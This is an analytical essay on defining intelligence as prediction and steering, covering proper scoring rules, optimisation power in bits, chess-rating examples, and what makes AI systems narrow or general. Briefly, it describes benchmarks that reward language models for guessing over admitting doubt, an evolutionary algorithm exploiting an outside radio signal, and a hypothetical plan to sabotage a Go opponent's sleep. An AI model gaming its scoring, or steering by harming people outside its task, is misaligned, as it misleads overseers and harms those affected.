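# Narrow and General Intelligence When Intelligence Is Defined as Prediction and Steering

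## Intelligence defined as prediction and steering

No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. Psychologists tend to list mental abilities. In 1996, for example, Ulric Neisser and colleagues listed understanding complex ideas, adapting to the environment, learning from experience and reasoning. Computer scientists more often define intelligence by results. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) considers these two definitions and three other established ones, and argues that the ability to predict would not satisfy any of the five by itself.

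In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would by default wipe out humanity, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by its results, as the ability to predict the world and steer it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Soares is its president, and both have worked on this danger for two decades, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Predicting means assigning probabilities to what one will observe, which can later be scored against what one does observe. Steering means choosing actions that lead to outcomes one ranks highly. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, gives everyday examples, such as expecting the sun to rise in the east for prediction and following directions to a place for steering.

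The definition specifies what a system does but not how it works inside. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains this choice by comparing intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster in its wheel have almost no parts in common, yet all of them turn some other form of energy into motion, and a rock does not. A definition based on pistons would exclude the rocket engine. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by its functions, prediction and steering.

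Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as an example of a predictor. If traders expect a company to report good earnings tomorrow, its share price is already high today. Anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading on the error, and the trade pushes the price towards the right value. People do sometimes beat the market. Warren Buffett, for example, made twelve billion dollars in six years from a stake in Bank of America. But that was a bet on one company among thousands, and someone who regularly made better predictions than the market about most companies would get rich faster than anyone has. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that almost nobody can predict most share prices much better than the market does.

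Their example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program. It checkmates its human opponent whatever the opponent tries. AI Frontiers notes that an onlooker can be sure of this result without being able to predict a single move. Stockfish steers chess games better than any person does, but it can't steer anything else.

### How to score a prediction

A definite prediction, such as "the sky is blue", is easy to check by looking. Most useful predictions are uncertain, and whether a predictor does best by reporting its true confidence depends on how it is scored. The supplement treats this as a training problem. Suppose a program assigns a number to each colour the sky might have, and its trainer rewards it in proportion to the number on the colour that turns up. The program will learn to assign an enormous number to every colour, so the trainer requires the numbers to behave like probabilities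 and add up to 100%.

A subtler fault of proportional reward is that it teaches the program to overstate its confidence. Suppose the sky has an 80% chance of being blue. A program that reports 100% for blue gets a reward of 1 on eight days in ten and nothing on the other two, for an average of 0.80. A program that reports the true chances, 80% for blue and 20% for anything else, gets 0.8 on the eight blue days and 0.2 on the other two, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64 because it mistakenly omits the second term.)

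The solution is to score the program by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is one bit for an outcome the program gave 50%, two bits for one it gave 25%, and one more bit for each further halving. In the sky example, reporting 80% brings a penalty of 0.32 bits on a blue day and 2.32 on any other, for an average of 0.72. Reporting 99% brings almost no penalty on blue days but 6.64 bits on other days, which raises the average to 1.34, so the program scores better by reporting its actual estimate of 80%.

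The table shows the average result for each of four reported probabilities when the true chance is 80%. The last column uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

| Reported chance | Proportional reward (higher is better) | Logarithmic cost in bits (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
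|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.160 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.80 | infinite | 0.200 |

The result does not depend on the figure of 80%. If the true chance is *p* and the report is *q*, the average logarithmic loss is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

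Since Brier's rule is also proper, the case for the logarithmic rule needs a further argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the logarithmic rule gives the same total score whether one asks a single large question or splits it into two smaller ones. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, a 50% chance to dry ground. The chance of both is then 40%. If both happen, the combined forecast loses 1.32 bits, and the separate forecasts lose 0.32 and 1.00 bits, which add up to the same total.

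McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives another argument for the rule. When a question has more than two possible answers, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened. In his example, Amy and Beatrice forecast a coin toss and a die roll that will happen only if the coin lands tails. Both give heads 70%, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing a six and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads, so the die is never rolled. Amy still gets a worse Brier score than Beatrice (0.140 against 0.135, where lower is better) because of her opinion about the die. The best-known complaint against the logarithmic score is that it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. McCutcheon thinks this penalty is fair, and notes that a forecaster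 who had allowed even one chance in a trillion would lose only about 40 bits.

Every strictly proper rule ranks the forecaster with the true probabilities first, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs. But their conclusion that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions is a little too strong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In the table, for example, a forecaster who always reports 50% beats one who always reports 99% on the logarithmic score but loses on the Brier score. So a claim that one flawed system predicts better than another can depend on the choice of rule.

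AI developers use this mathematics daily. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict the next word of a text by optimizing a logarithmic score. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential tests of finished models and found that nearly all mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model scores better by guessing than by admitting doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the same right-or-wrong reward as a standard choice for training models to reason, and uses proper scoring rules for models that must also state their confidence. In *SanSi* (2026), the training subtracts the model's stated probability from its reward, which on average amounts to a Brier score. Over three training runs, the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success, ranged from 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 under ordinary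 supervised training.

### Why steering has a free choice of destination

Good predictors with the same information end up agreeing because they are predicting the same world. Any competent system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or the dark of night, and never plaid. Good steerers can pursue different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of Alice, who loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. A pineapple pizza on the table means that Alice has steered badly or that Bob has steered well, and nobody can tell how competent either of them is without knowing what they wanted.

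They find support in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to anyone who chooses among gambles and whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency, such as having preferences that don't run in a circle. Each outcome can then be given a number, called a utility, so that the chooser always takes the gamble with the highest average utility. Suppose a woman prefers swimming to walking and walking to staying at home. If she values a guaranteed walk exactly as much as a 70% chance of a swim and a 30% chance of staying at home, then on a scale from 0 for home to 1 for the swim, the walk has a utility of 0.7. The theorem would hold just as well for someone whose number was 0.1 or whose order of preference was reversed, because it requires consistency but doesn't limit what the chooser wants.

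The original theorem takes the probabilities as given, but later results, most importantly Leonard Savage's of 1954, derive the chooser's beliefs as well. Yudkowsky and Soares read these theorems, taken together, as showing that any mind that does a hard task very efficiently is in effect doing two jobs, forming beliefs and satisfying preferences, even if no part of it handles numbers. Their example of inefficiency is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides that they were probably sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a small payment and the fox refuses, he has either wasted energy jumping or missed a bargain. His failure to get the grapes has influenced his prediction of how they taste. No real mind is perfectly efficient, so the theorems describe an ideal that capable systems approach rather than how those systems work internally.

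The choice of goal is free, but what counts as steering well toward it is not. An instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil will want to go, and an observer who knows a system's goal can judge how well the system reaches it. One proposal, optimisation power, measures this by how improbable such a good outcome would have been without the system's effort.

In practice, prediction and steering are hard to separate. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and change the plan if it turns out to need stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next means choosing an action in pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody could build a superhuman predictor that did no steering.

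*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, disputes this. It argues that the definition merges understanding with acting and so assumes the book's conclusion about danger. Google Maps predicts the length of a commute but cannot clear the traffic. A weather model that could run experiments would forecast better than one that could not, but it still would not control the weather. The reviewer is right that a predictor needs no power over the thing it predicts. But someone must steer the research by deciding which measurements to take and which models to try. Engineers do this for Google Maps, and a machine that did more of its own research would do more of this steering itself. The review also notes that markets steer as well as predict, since prices draw resources towards their most valued uses, so the stock market is a less pure example of prediction than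 the supplement suggests.

### A stipulation, and the complaint that it is circular

The definition does not depend on consciousness or likeness to human beings. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to think of artificial prediction and steering when they see the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their book, but they accept that other people may use the word "intelligence" differently elsewhere.

A stipulated definition can be more or less useful, but not true or false. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition stays fairly close to ordinary usage, is exact, leads to further findings and is simple. Defining intelligence as prediction and steering is simple, and the mathematics of scoring predictions makes the predictive half fairly exact. The definition departs furthest from ordinary usage when it counts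 the stock market as intelligent. Chen prefers a similar definition, the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He includes benefit because of cases such as two people who both foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella, whom a definition based on prediction alone would rate equal. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, as Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports, so the pairing is not limited to writers who expect AI to be catastrophic.

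Critics suspect that such definitions are circular. If Stockfish wins because it is intelligent and counts as intelligent because it wins, the word appears to explain nothing. *Belief in intelligence*, an older essay by Yudkowsky, gives the best reply. Yudkowsky cannot predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and his guess would be the same for a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, and the game could prove him wrong. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city cannot predict any of the driver's turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. The reasoning is not circular, because the evidence for the skill comes from past games and the prediction is about a new one.

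Calling someone intelligent also rules out other explanations for their success. A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* compares the word with "fast". If we say that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we deny that it had a head start, just as we deny that General Lee merely had more men if we say that he won his battles because he was intelligent. Neither statement is the deepest explanation available, but both are informative.

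Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Rulers get their way because millions of people accept their authority, and physicists do not run the world. A partial answer is to hold resources equal, as chess does by giving both players the same pieces. A commenter on *Belief in intelligence* suggests the test of moving an agent to new surroundings, which may change its wealth but not its intelligence. Nobody can run that test cleanly outside games. Moreover, winning followers is itself a steering skill, so part of Stalin's success does count as intelligence under this definition.

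*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, responds to the objection that the concept is vague. It notes that people made fire long before they understood combustion, and argues that something real lies behind the 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry that humans won in thirty years while chimpanzees won none. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares "intelligence" with "strength", a convenient summary of many separate facts about what someone can lift or grip. That summary would be worthless if arm strength had no connection with grip strength. Similarly, a definition cannot settle whether one word can cover skill at chess, driving and persuasion, because that is a question of fact.

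### Domain, peak skill and breadth

Another comment on *Belief in intelligence* raises the case of the thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, so it steers by this definition. It steers only one quantity by one means, so the sensible response is to include it at the very bottom of the scale and ask what puts other systems higher.

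Systems can differ in peak skill and in breadth. A domain is a part of the world with its own objects, rules and possible actions, such as chess, driving or persuasion. Peak skill is how well a system performs in its best domain. Breadth is the range of domains in which it can predict and steer well, or can learn to. The chess engine Stockfish has enormous peak skill but almost no breadth, so it is a narrow system. A person plays far worse chess but can also drive to the shop and persuade a neighbour to feed the cat. A general system has great breadth. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, also from the supplement, treats generality as a matter of degree, so the term does not imply human-level ability, let alone unlimited ability.

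A system's peak skill and its breadth cannot be inferred from each other. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about a system's other abilities, and that errors on some tasks do not disprove outstanding general intelligence. An AI system can be superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition counts both peak skill and breadth as intelligence without specifying their relative weight. It remains an open question whether what a system can bring about in the world depends more on its breadth than on its best single skill.

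## Strong steering confined to one domain

Comparing Stockfish's skill at chess with other kinds of steering requires a common unit. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation power by the improbability of the result, expressed in bits.

### Counting bits of steering

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the system's order of preference among the possible outcomes and a way of measuring how large any group of outcomes is. If the outcomes are few and equally likely, it is enough to count them:

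1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst by the system's own preferences.
2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached, including that one, and divide by the total.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of this share.

Suppose there are eight outcomes and the system reaches the second best. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least as good as the one it reached, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. As Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization*, a process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target of one in a million.

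When some outcomes are more likely than others, probabilities replace the count. The optimisation power of reaching outcome *x* is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the chance of getting *x* or something better without the system's effort.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. It also lets us add separate achievements together. A system that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and an unrelated one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a joint target of one in 32 (5 bits).

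Steering can be strong without reaching the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is the Toyota Corolla, which consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Faster and safer cars are possible, but only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be vehicles at all, so the Corolla's designers still achieved an extremely rare outcome.

Optimisation power is measured in the same bits as the logarithmic score for predictions. It is the penalty for a forecaster who assumed that nothing was steering and then saw a result this good. A very improbable success is therefore evidence of steering, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the inference also depends on what a steerer would have achieved. If we know that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being an optimiser, even though chance alone would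 do so well only once in 1,024 tries.

The measure also needs a preference order that the observer did not invent after seeing the outcome. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, any particular draw has a chance of about one in 14 million. Someone could say that the lottery "wanted" the six numbers it drew and credit it with almost 24 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to ask whether attributing a goal to the system shortens the description of what happens. The lottery's supposed goal takes as many bits to state as the numbers themselves, and it does not help to predict next week's draw. Stockfish's goal of checkmate can be stated in a few words, and knowing it lets an observer predict the results of thousands of games.

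### A chess win worth ten bits

Chess players' Elo ratings can be used to estimate what would have happened without the engine. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) gives the expected score of a player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher as 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Against him, an amateur rated 1604 would have an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(1200/400)) = 1/1001 under the Elo formula, or about one point in a thousand games. If an engine chose the amateur's moves and won, it would have exerted log₂ 1001 ≈ 9.97 bits of steering, treating the expected score as the chance of a win.

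That figure depends on which player the engine replaced. In the table, the opponent is always Carlsen, and only the replaced player changes.

| Rating of the player the engine replaces | Expected score against 2804 | Bits for the engine's win |
|---|---|---|
| 2804 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2404 | 1/11 | 3.5 |
| 2004 | 1/101 | 6.7 |
| 1604 | 1/1001 | 10.0 |

The engine and its moves could be identical in all four rows. If the engine had replaced one that would have won 99 games in 100, its win would be worth about 0.01 bits. Yudkowsky's own baseline is random selection, which gives far larger numbers. If a win takes 40 moves and one legal move in ten is good enough each time, random play would succeed once in 10⁴⁰ games, and the win would be worth 133 bits.

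Even with the baseline fixed, ten bits is a rough figure. It is too low because it treats an expected score as the chance of winning, when part of that score comes from draws, as Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. In the games Milvang counted, players rated 2300 with the black pieces won 13.4% of the time against opponents rated 2500 and drew 17.3%, for an average score of 22%. A win for one of these players counts for 2.9 bits when calculated from the chance of winning, but only 2.2 bits when calculated from the average score.

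Another error works in the opposite direction. In a database of about 2.1 million games, Berg found that weaker players score better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts. His model estimates that a 2400-rated player with White would perform like a 2573-rated player against Carlsen, then rated 2872, partly because White moves first. That lowers the value of a win in this player's place from 4.0 bits to 2.7. Applying the formula to a gap of 1,200 points is also an extrapolation, because that is about twice the widest gap at which Milvang compared his model with real results.

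Even with these corrections, the figure would measure only steering within chess. The ranking included only a win, a draw and a loss, so an engine that could also run a shipping company would score the same ten bits as one that could not. The figure also doesn't measure how important the outcome is. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the two positions are equally likely, setting the switch correctly takes one bit, a tenth of the figure for the chess game.

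### Why "efficient" and why "cross-domain"

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. Each adjective excludes something that would otherwise count as highly intelligent.

The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, because it never worked outside the domain its makers designed it for. Yudkowsky compares it to a bee, which builds hives but not dams, and a beaver, which builds dams but not hives. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. The skill of Deep Blue's makers does not make the program cross-domain. They had to optimise the program once, while the program had to optimise each game it played, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

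Yudkowsky gives further reasons for a cross-domain definition in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand breaks the rules of chess, but in most of life such a shortcut is a creative solution, and a definition tied to one game would not credit it. A system also should not score highly if it could not build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to. "Cross-domain" cannot mean every domain, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that does well in all possible worlds.

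The word "efficient" excludes natural selection. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, so it is not narrow, but it works by trying out variations in real organisms and took billions of years. Yudkowsky argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. A commenter on *Optimization* points out that if a measure ignored the resources used, the "best" algorithm would usually be an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best.

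Money raises the same problem. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, which explains the definition for beginners, describes a case in which Bill Gates gives the writer ten billion dollars. The writer could now achieve far more goals in far more settings but would be no more intelligent. The proposed solution divides optimisation power by the resources used. This also answers a suggestion Yudkowsky once heard from an AI researcher, to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He replies that these are resources the system uses, and that counting them towards its intelligence is like judging a programmer by how many lines of code a job took.

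### Dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson, in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked what distinguished this kind of intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that one should divide by resources. Hanson replied that this made little sense and that a production function would be better.

A production function describes how output on a task depends on the inputs and on the features of the producer. For a chess engine, the inputs might be processor speed, memory and thinking time, and one feature would be the quality of its search method. An economist can then ask how much output grows when one input grows and the rest stay fixed. Even with this framework, Hanson thought it was hard to group very different tasks and inputs into a few useful categories, and to decide which features count as intelligence.

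Simply dividing bits by the number of tries is misleading, as blind search shows. A program that tries *N* random outcomes and keeps the best one exerts about log₂ *N* bits. A thousand tries yield about 10 bits, or one bit per hundred tries, while a million yield about 20, or one bit per fifty thousand. Division makes the program look 500 times less intelligent on the longer run, even though its method is the same.

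Yudkowsky accepts the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Dividing bits by steps gives the same result for both, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. Blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to go from 40 bits to 80, while the second mind needed only twice as many steps as the first. He calls the division "handwaving", a way of reminding people to pay attention to resources.

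But Yudkowsky does not accept that production functions solve the problem. Economists can add up steel and labour because both have market prices, while much of what a mind uses and produces has no natural unit. Two copies of a computer file are worth about as much as one, and writing an essay that draws on a thousand memories does not use them up. Market prices also come from traders' judgments, so we cannot use them to measure the market's own intelligence. To use a production function, we must already know what counts as output, whereas Yudkowsky wants to infer a system's goals by watching it and to compare systems whose goals differ.

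Yudkowsky suggests that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. A commenter on the essay raises the case of a human mind, which might not benefit from ten times as much memory and might not work at all with half its present resources. If one system is better with little computing power and another is better with a lot, neither is simply more intelligent. Hanson's curves would show this crossing, which a single ratio would hide. Hanson therefore has the stronger argument about how to account for resources, though someone would still have to choose the units for his framework.

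Neither approach fully separates intelligence from wealth. The complaint about Stalin can be answered by holding resources equal, as in chess, but that requires separating the system from its resources, which is hard to do. A commenter on *Optimization* says that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but could manage only a litter on a desert island. Some of the difference comes from tools and some from other people's discoveries. Once he has learned those discoveries, it is unclear whether they count as his resources or as part of his ability. Yudkowsky replies that this is one reason he speaks of "optimization processes". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, so the process that exerts the bits is much larger than any one engineer.

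### Choosing the baseline and the scale

Fifteen years later, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) asked in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* whether optimisation could have a mathematical theory like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures every kind of message in bits. They reviewed several candidates, including Yudkowsky's, and found none fully satisfactory.

Every version they consider requires a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does not act or takes some standard action. The Elo formula provided one in the chess example, but there is seldom an equivalent outside games. A commenter on their essay calls choosing this distribution "the entire problem, basically". In the commenter's example, getting a taco in a desert should need more optimisation than getting one in Berkeley, but only someone who already knows what makes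 tacos hard to get in deserts can write down the default probabilities.

In the earlier example of a driver who takes unpredictable turns and reaches the airport, a natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction. The passenger does not believe the driver turns at random, so to construct this baseline, the passenger has to set aside the knowledge that the driver is trying to get somewhere, but keep everything else they know about the city. This requires already having identified the steering that the calculation was supposed to measure. That is easy with one driver and one destination, but with a company or an ecosystem, people could reasonably disagree about what to leave out.

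Another problem is that the number of bits depends on how many outcomes are possible. Suppose a program must print a whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, the program scores 33 bits. With room for twenty, it scores 66 for the same output and the same effort. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives a more extreme case, comparing the task of outputting ten million identical binary digits with that of outputting ten million that form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. A few lines of code can do the first task, but only two strings solve it, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings would make a pleasant song, so the second task is worth fewer bits even though it is much harder.

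Yudkowsky answers that the first task looks easy because we immediately see the short program. Someone who could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it the harder of the two. He concludes that impressiveness is a more complicated quantity than optimisation power and should be defined in terms of it. The reply is consistent, but it means that a large number of bits need not indicate great ability.

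The measure also does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. A system that reaches the second best of three outcomes gets the same credit whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Utilities, the numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns to outcomes, contain this information, but the theorem does not fix their zero point or unit. They can be rescaled, as temperatures can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a measure of optimisation should not change when they are.

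MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried counting utility upwards from the worst possible outcome. They asked what fraction of the default expected utility above that floor comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Take eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The top two contribute 13 of the 28 units in total, so the second-best outcome earns log₂(28/13), or 1.11 bits. Now add a ninth outcome that is a million units worse than the others and has no chance of happening. The floor drops, the original eight outcomes all look about equally good by comparison, and the score for the second best rises to 2.00 bits. An event that cannot occur has changed the measurement. (They write that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but on their formula it brings the score back to Yudkowsky's original figure.)

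Another proposal they examine, by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities and measures optimisation by how briefly the result can be described. They show that each extra "bit" on this measure is one extra unit of utility, so multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplies the bits by ten.

One commenter defends the original measure by separating optimisation from agency. An agent that chooses between gambles needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Otherwise it cannot choose between a 70% chance of something good with a 30% chance of something poor, and a 60% chance of something excellent with a 40% chance of something terrible. But some processes, such as natural selection, move the world up a preference ordering without choosing between gambles. If so, a measure of optimisation needs only the ordering, and the lack of utilities is not a defect. This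 defence answers the objection about utilities but does not solve the problem of the default distribution.

Yudkowsky said that nobody could calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal to approximate. It is most useful in a closed game with an agreed baseline, where it can rank two players who play the same side. A system's bits in chess, driving and persuasion aren't comparable, so adding them up would not measure its breadth.

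### The edge of a domain

A Go match is a physical event, so it isn't a fully closed domain, though it is easy to treat as one. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes real games from "logical" ones, in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are unbreakable laws of physics. In a real game of chess, a player could bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or move the pieces while nobody was looking. Even real noughts and crosses has no firm boundary, because everything in the physical world affects everything else at least slightly. Yudkowsky gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, whose gravity pulls on the Moon. He has to imagine noughts and crosses as a purely logical game to get a domain that is indisputably narrow.

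In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. The final position on the real board had many causes besides the moves, including how Lee had slept, his professional pride, the prize money, the car that brought him to the venue, and the computers that ran AlphaGo. Someone who wanted AlphaGo to win could have phoned Lee in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day.

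AlphaGo could not have come up with that plan. To do so, a system would have to learn that it has a human opponent, that humans play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. Each fact belongs to a different subject, and the plan fails if one is missing. AlphaGo knew none of them, and its strength at Go could not make up for that.

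AlphaGo's steering was confined to Go partly because its model represented only positions on a Go board. It could compare millions of continuations of a game, but it could not consider an outcome such as a tired opponent, because nothing in the model represented people, telephones or sleep.

AlphaGo also lacked a suitable action. It could only output legal moves, so it could not have placed a call even with a perfect model of Lee's sleep. Connecting it to a telephone line would have let it place a call, but it could not have predicted the consequences.

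The third thing AlphaGo lacked was the ability to learn either of these. Training improved its judgment of positions and moves, and more of the same training would have improved it further. But that training would never have taught AlphaGo about telephones, because they don't appear in games of Go. This gap is the most serious of the three, because a system that can learn new representations and find new actions can fill the other two itself, as people do when they learn what a telephone is and how to use one.

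A system can use something without having a model of it. In one well-known experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build a clock circuit out of transistors instead produced a radio that picked up an outside signal. The algorithm had no concept of radio. It tried physical circuits and kept those that worked, so any physical effect that improved the result could influence what it selected. AlphaGo, by contrast, searched only within the logical game, where the rules determined what counted as a win, so no trick outside the board could have improved a move's score.

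A system's domain therefore depends on the system as well as on the subject. A cause that could change the outcome is outside the domain if the system does not model it, cannot act on it, and cannot discover it by learning. Lee and AlphaGo played the same game, but Lee could have thought about the program's power supply, which was outside AlphaGo's model. AlphaGo's successors AlphaZero and MuZero extended this domain by learning several games with one method, but they were still limited to games.

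## What makes a system general

People call a system general for three reasons. It may already do many tasks, it may be able to learn many tasks, or learning in one domain may improve it in another, which researchers call transfer. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A program that put Stockfish, a route planner and a weather model behind a single menu would do three jobs but could not learn a fourth. A learning program might master any board game after a few million practice games, yet start from nothing each time. Transfer is why someone who speaks Spanish usually learns Italian faster than someone who speaks only English.

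A list of test scores shows only what a system can do now. To find out what it can learn, testers must give it something new to learn. To detect transfer, they must also compare it with a system that lacked the earlier training.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but neither could survive doing what the other does. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed themselves. Their ancestors never had to build a moon rocket or a skyscraper, so natural selection cannot have written the necessary knowledge into their genes, and people must have learned it.

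This is good advice, since a printed encyclopaedia contains more facts than any of its readers knows but cannot learn new ones. But knowledge does help with learning, and a student who already knows chemistry will learn biochemistry faster. Aircraft and submarines, like the nuclear power plant, are better evidence of what people can learn together than of what one person can learn alone.

### Memorised routes and a map

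In another of the supplement's examples, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs. To reach the hardware shop, she turns left on Third Street, turns left again at the second traffic light, drives two more blocks and turns right into the car park. She learns the routes to the grocery shop and her office separately. Beth studies a map of the town instead.

Alice may well be faster on her own routes, because Beth has to stop and plan. But Beth can drive to an address she has never visited, or find a way round the rush-hour traffic. She would even have an advantage in designing the streets of another town.

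The gap between Alice and Beth grows with the size of the town. Among 20 places there are 380 possible trips, counting each direction separately, and Alice would have to memorise every one to match Beth. If a new shop opens, Alice has to memorise 40 more trips, while Beth only has to add one point to her map.

Alice would score higher than Beth on a driving test limited to Alice's three routes. An examiner would discover Beth's advantage only by closing a road or naming a new destination. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 survey, argues that an artificial agent should likewise acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, rather than a separate model for every task. Beth's map helps her with another town because both have streets, but it won't help her cook. The example leaves open how widely such knowledge can apply.

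### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across some scope of tasks. Measuring that efficiency requires accounting for the system's prior knowledge, the amount of experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from those it had met before. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

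Chollet rejects skill alone as a measure of intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill without making it any better at learning. One way is for an engineer to look at a question from an IQ test, work out the method and write it as a program. The program will answer such questions correctly, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof, and says it is no more intelligent than they are.

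The other way is to supply a lot of data. Chollet imagines a large table that pairs situations in a video game with good actions. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries, this program could play any game for which its makers can generate unlimited examples. But its ability to generalise depends only on its rule for judging similarity, so adding entries doesn't improve it.

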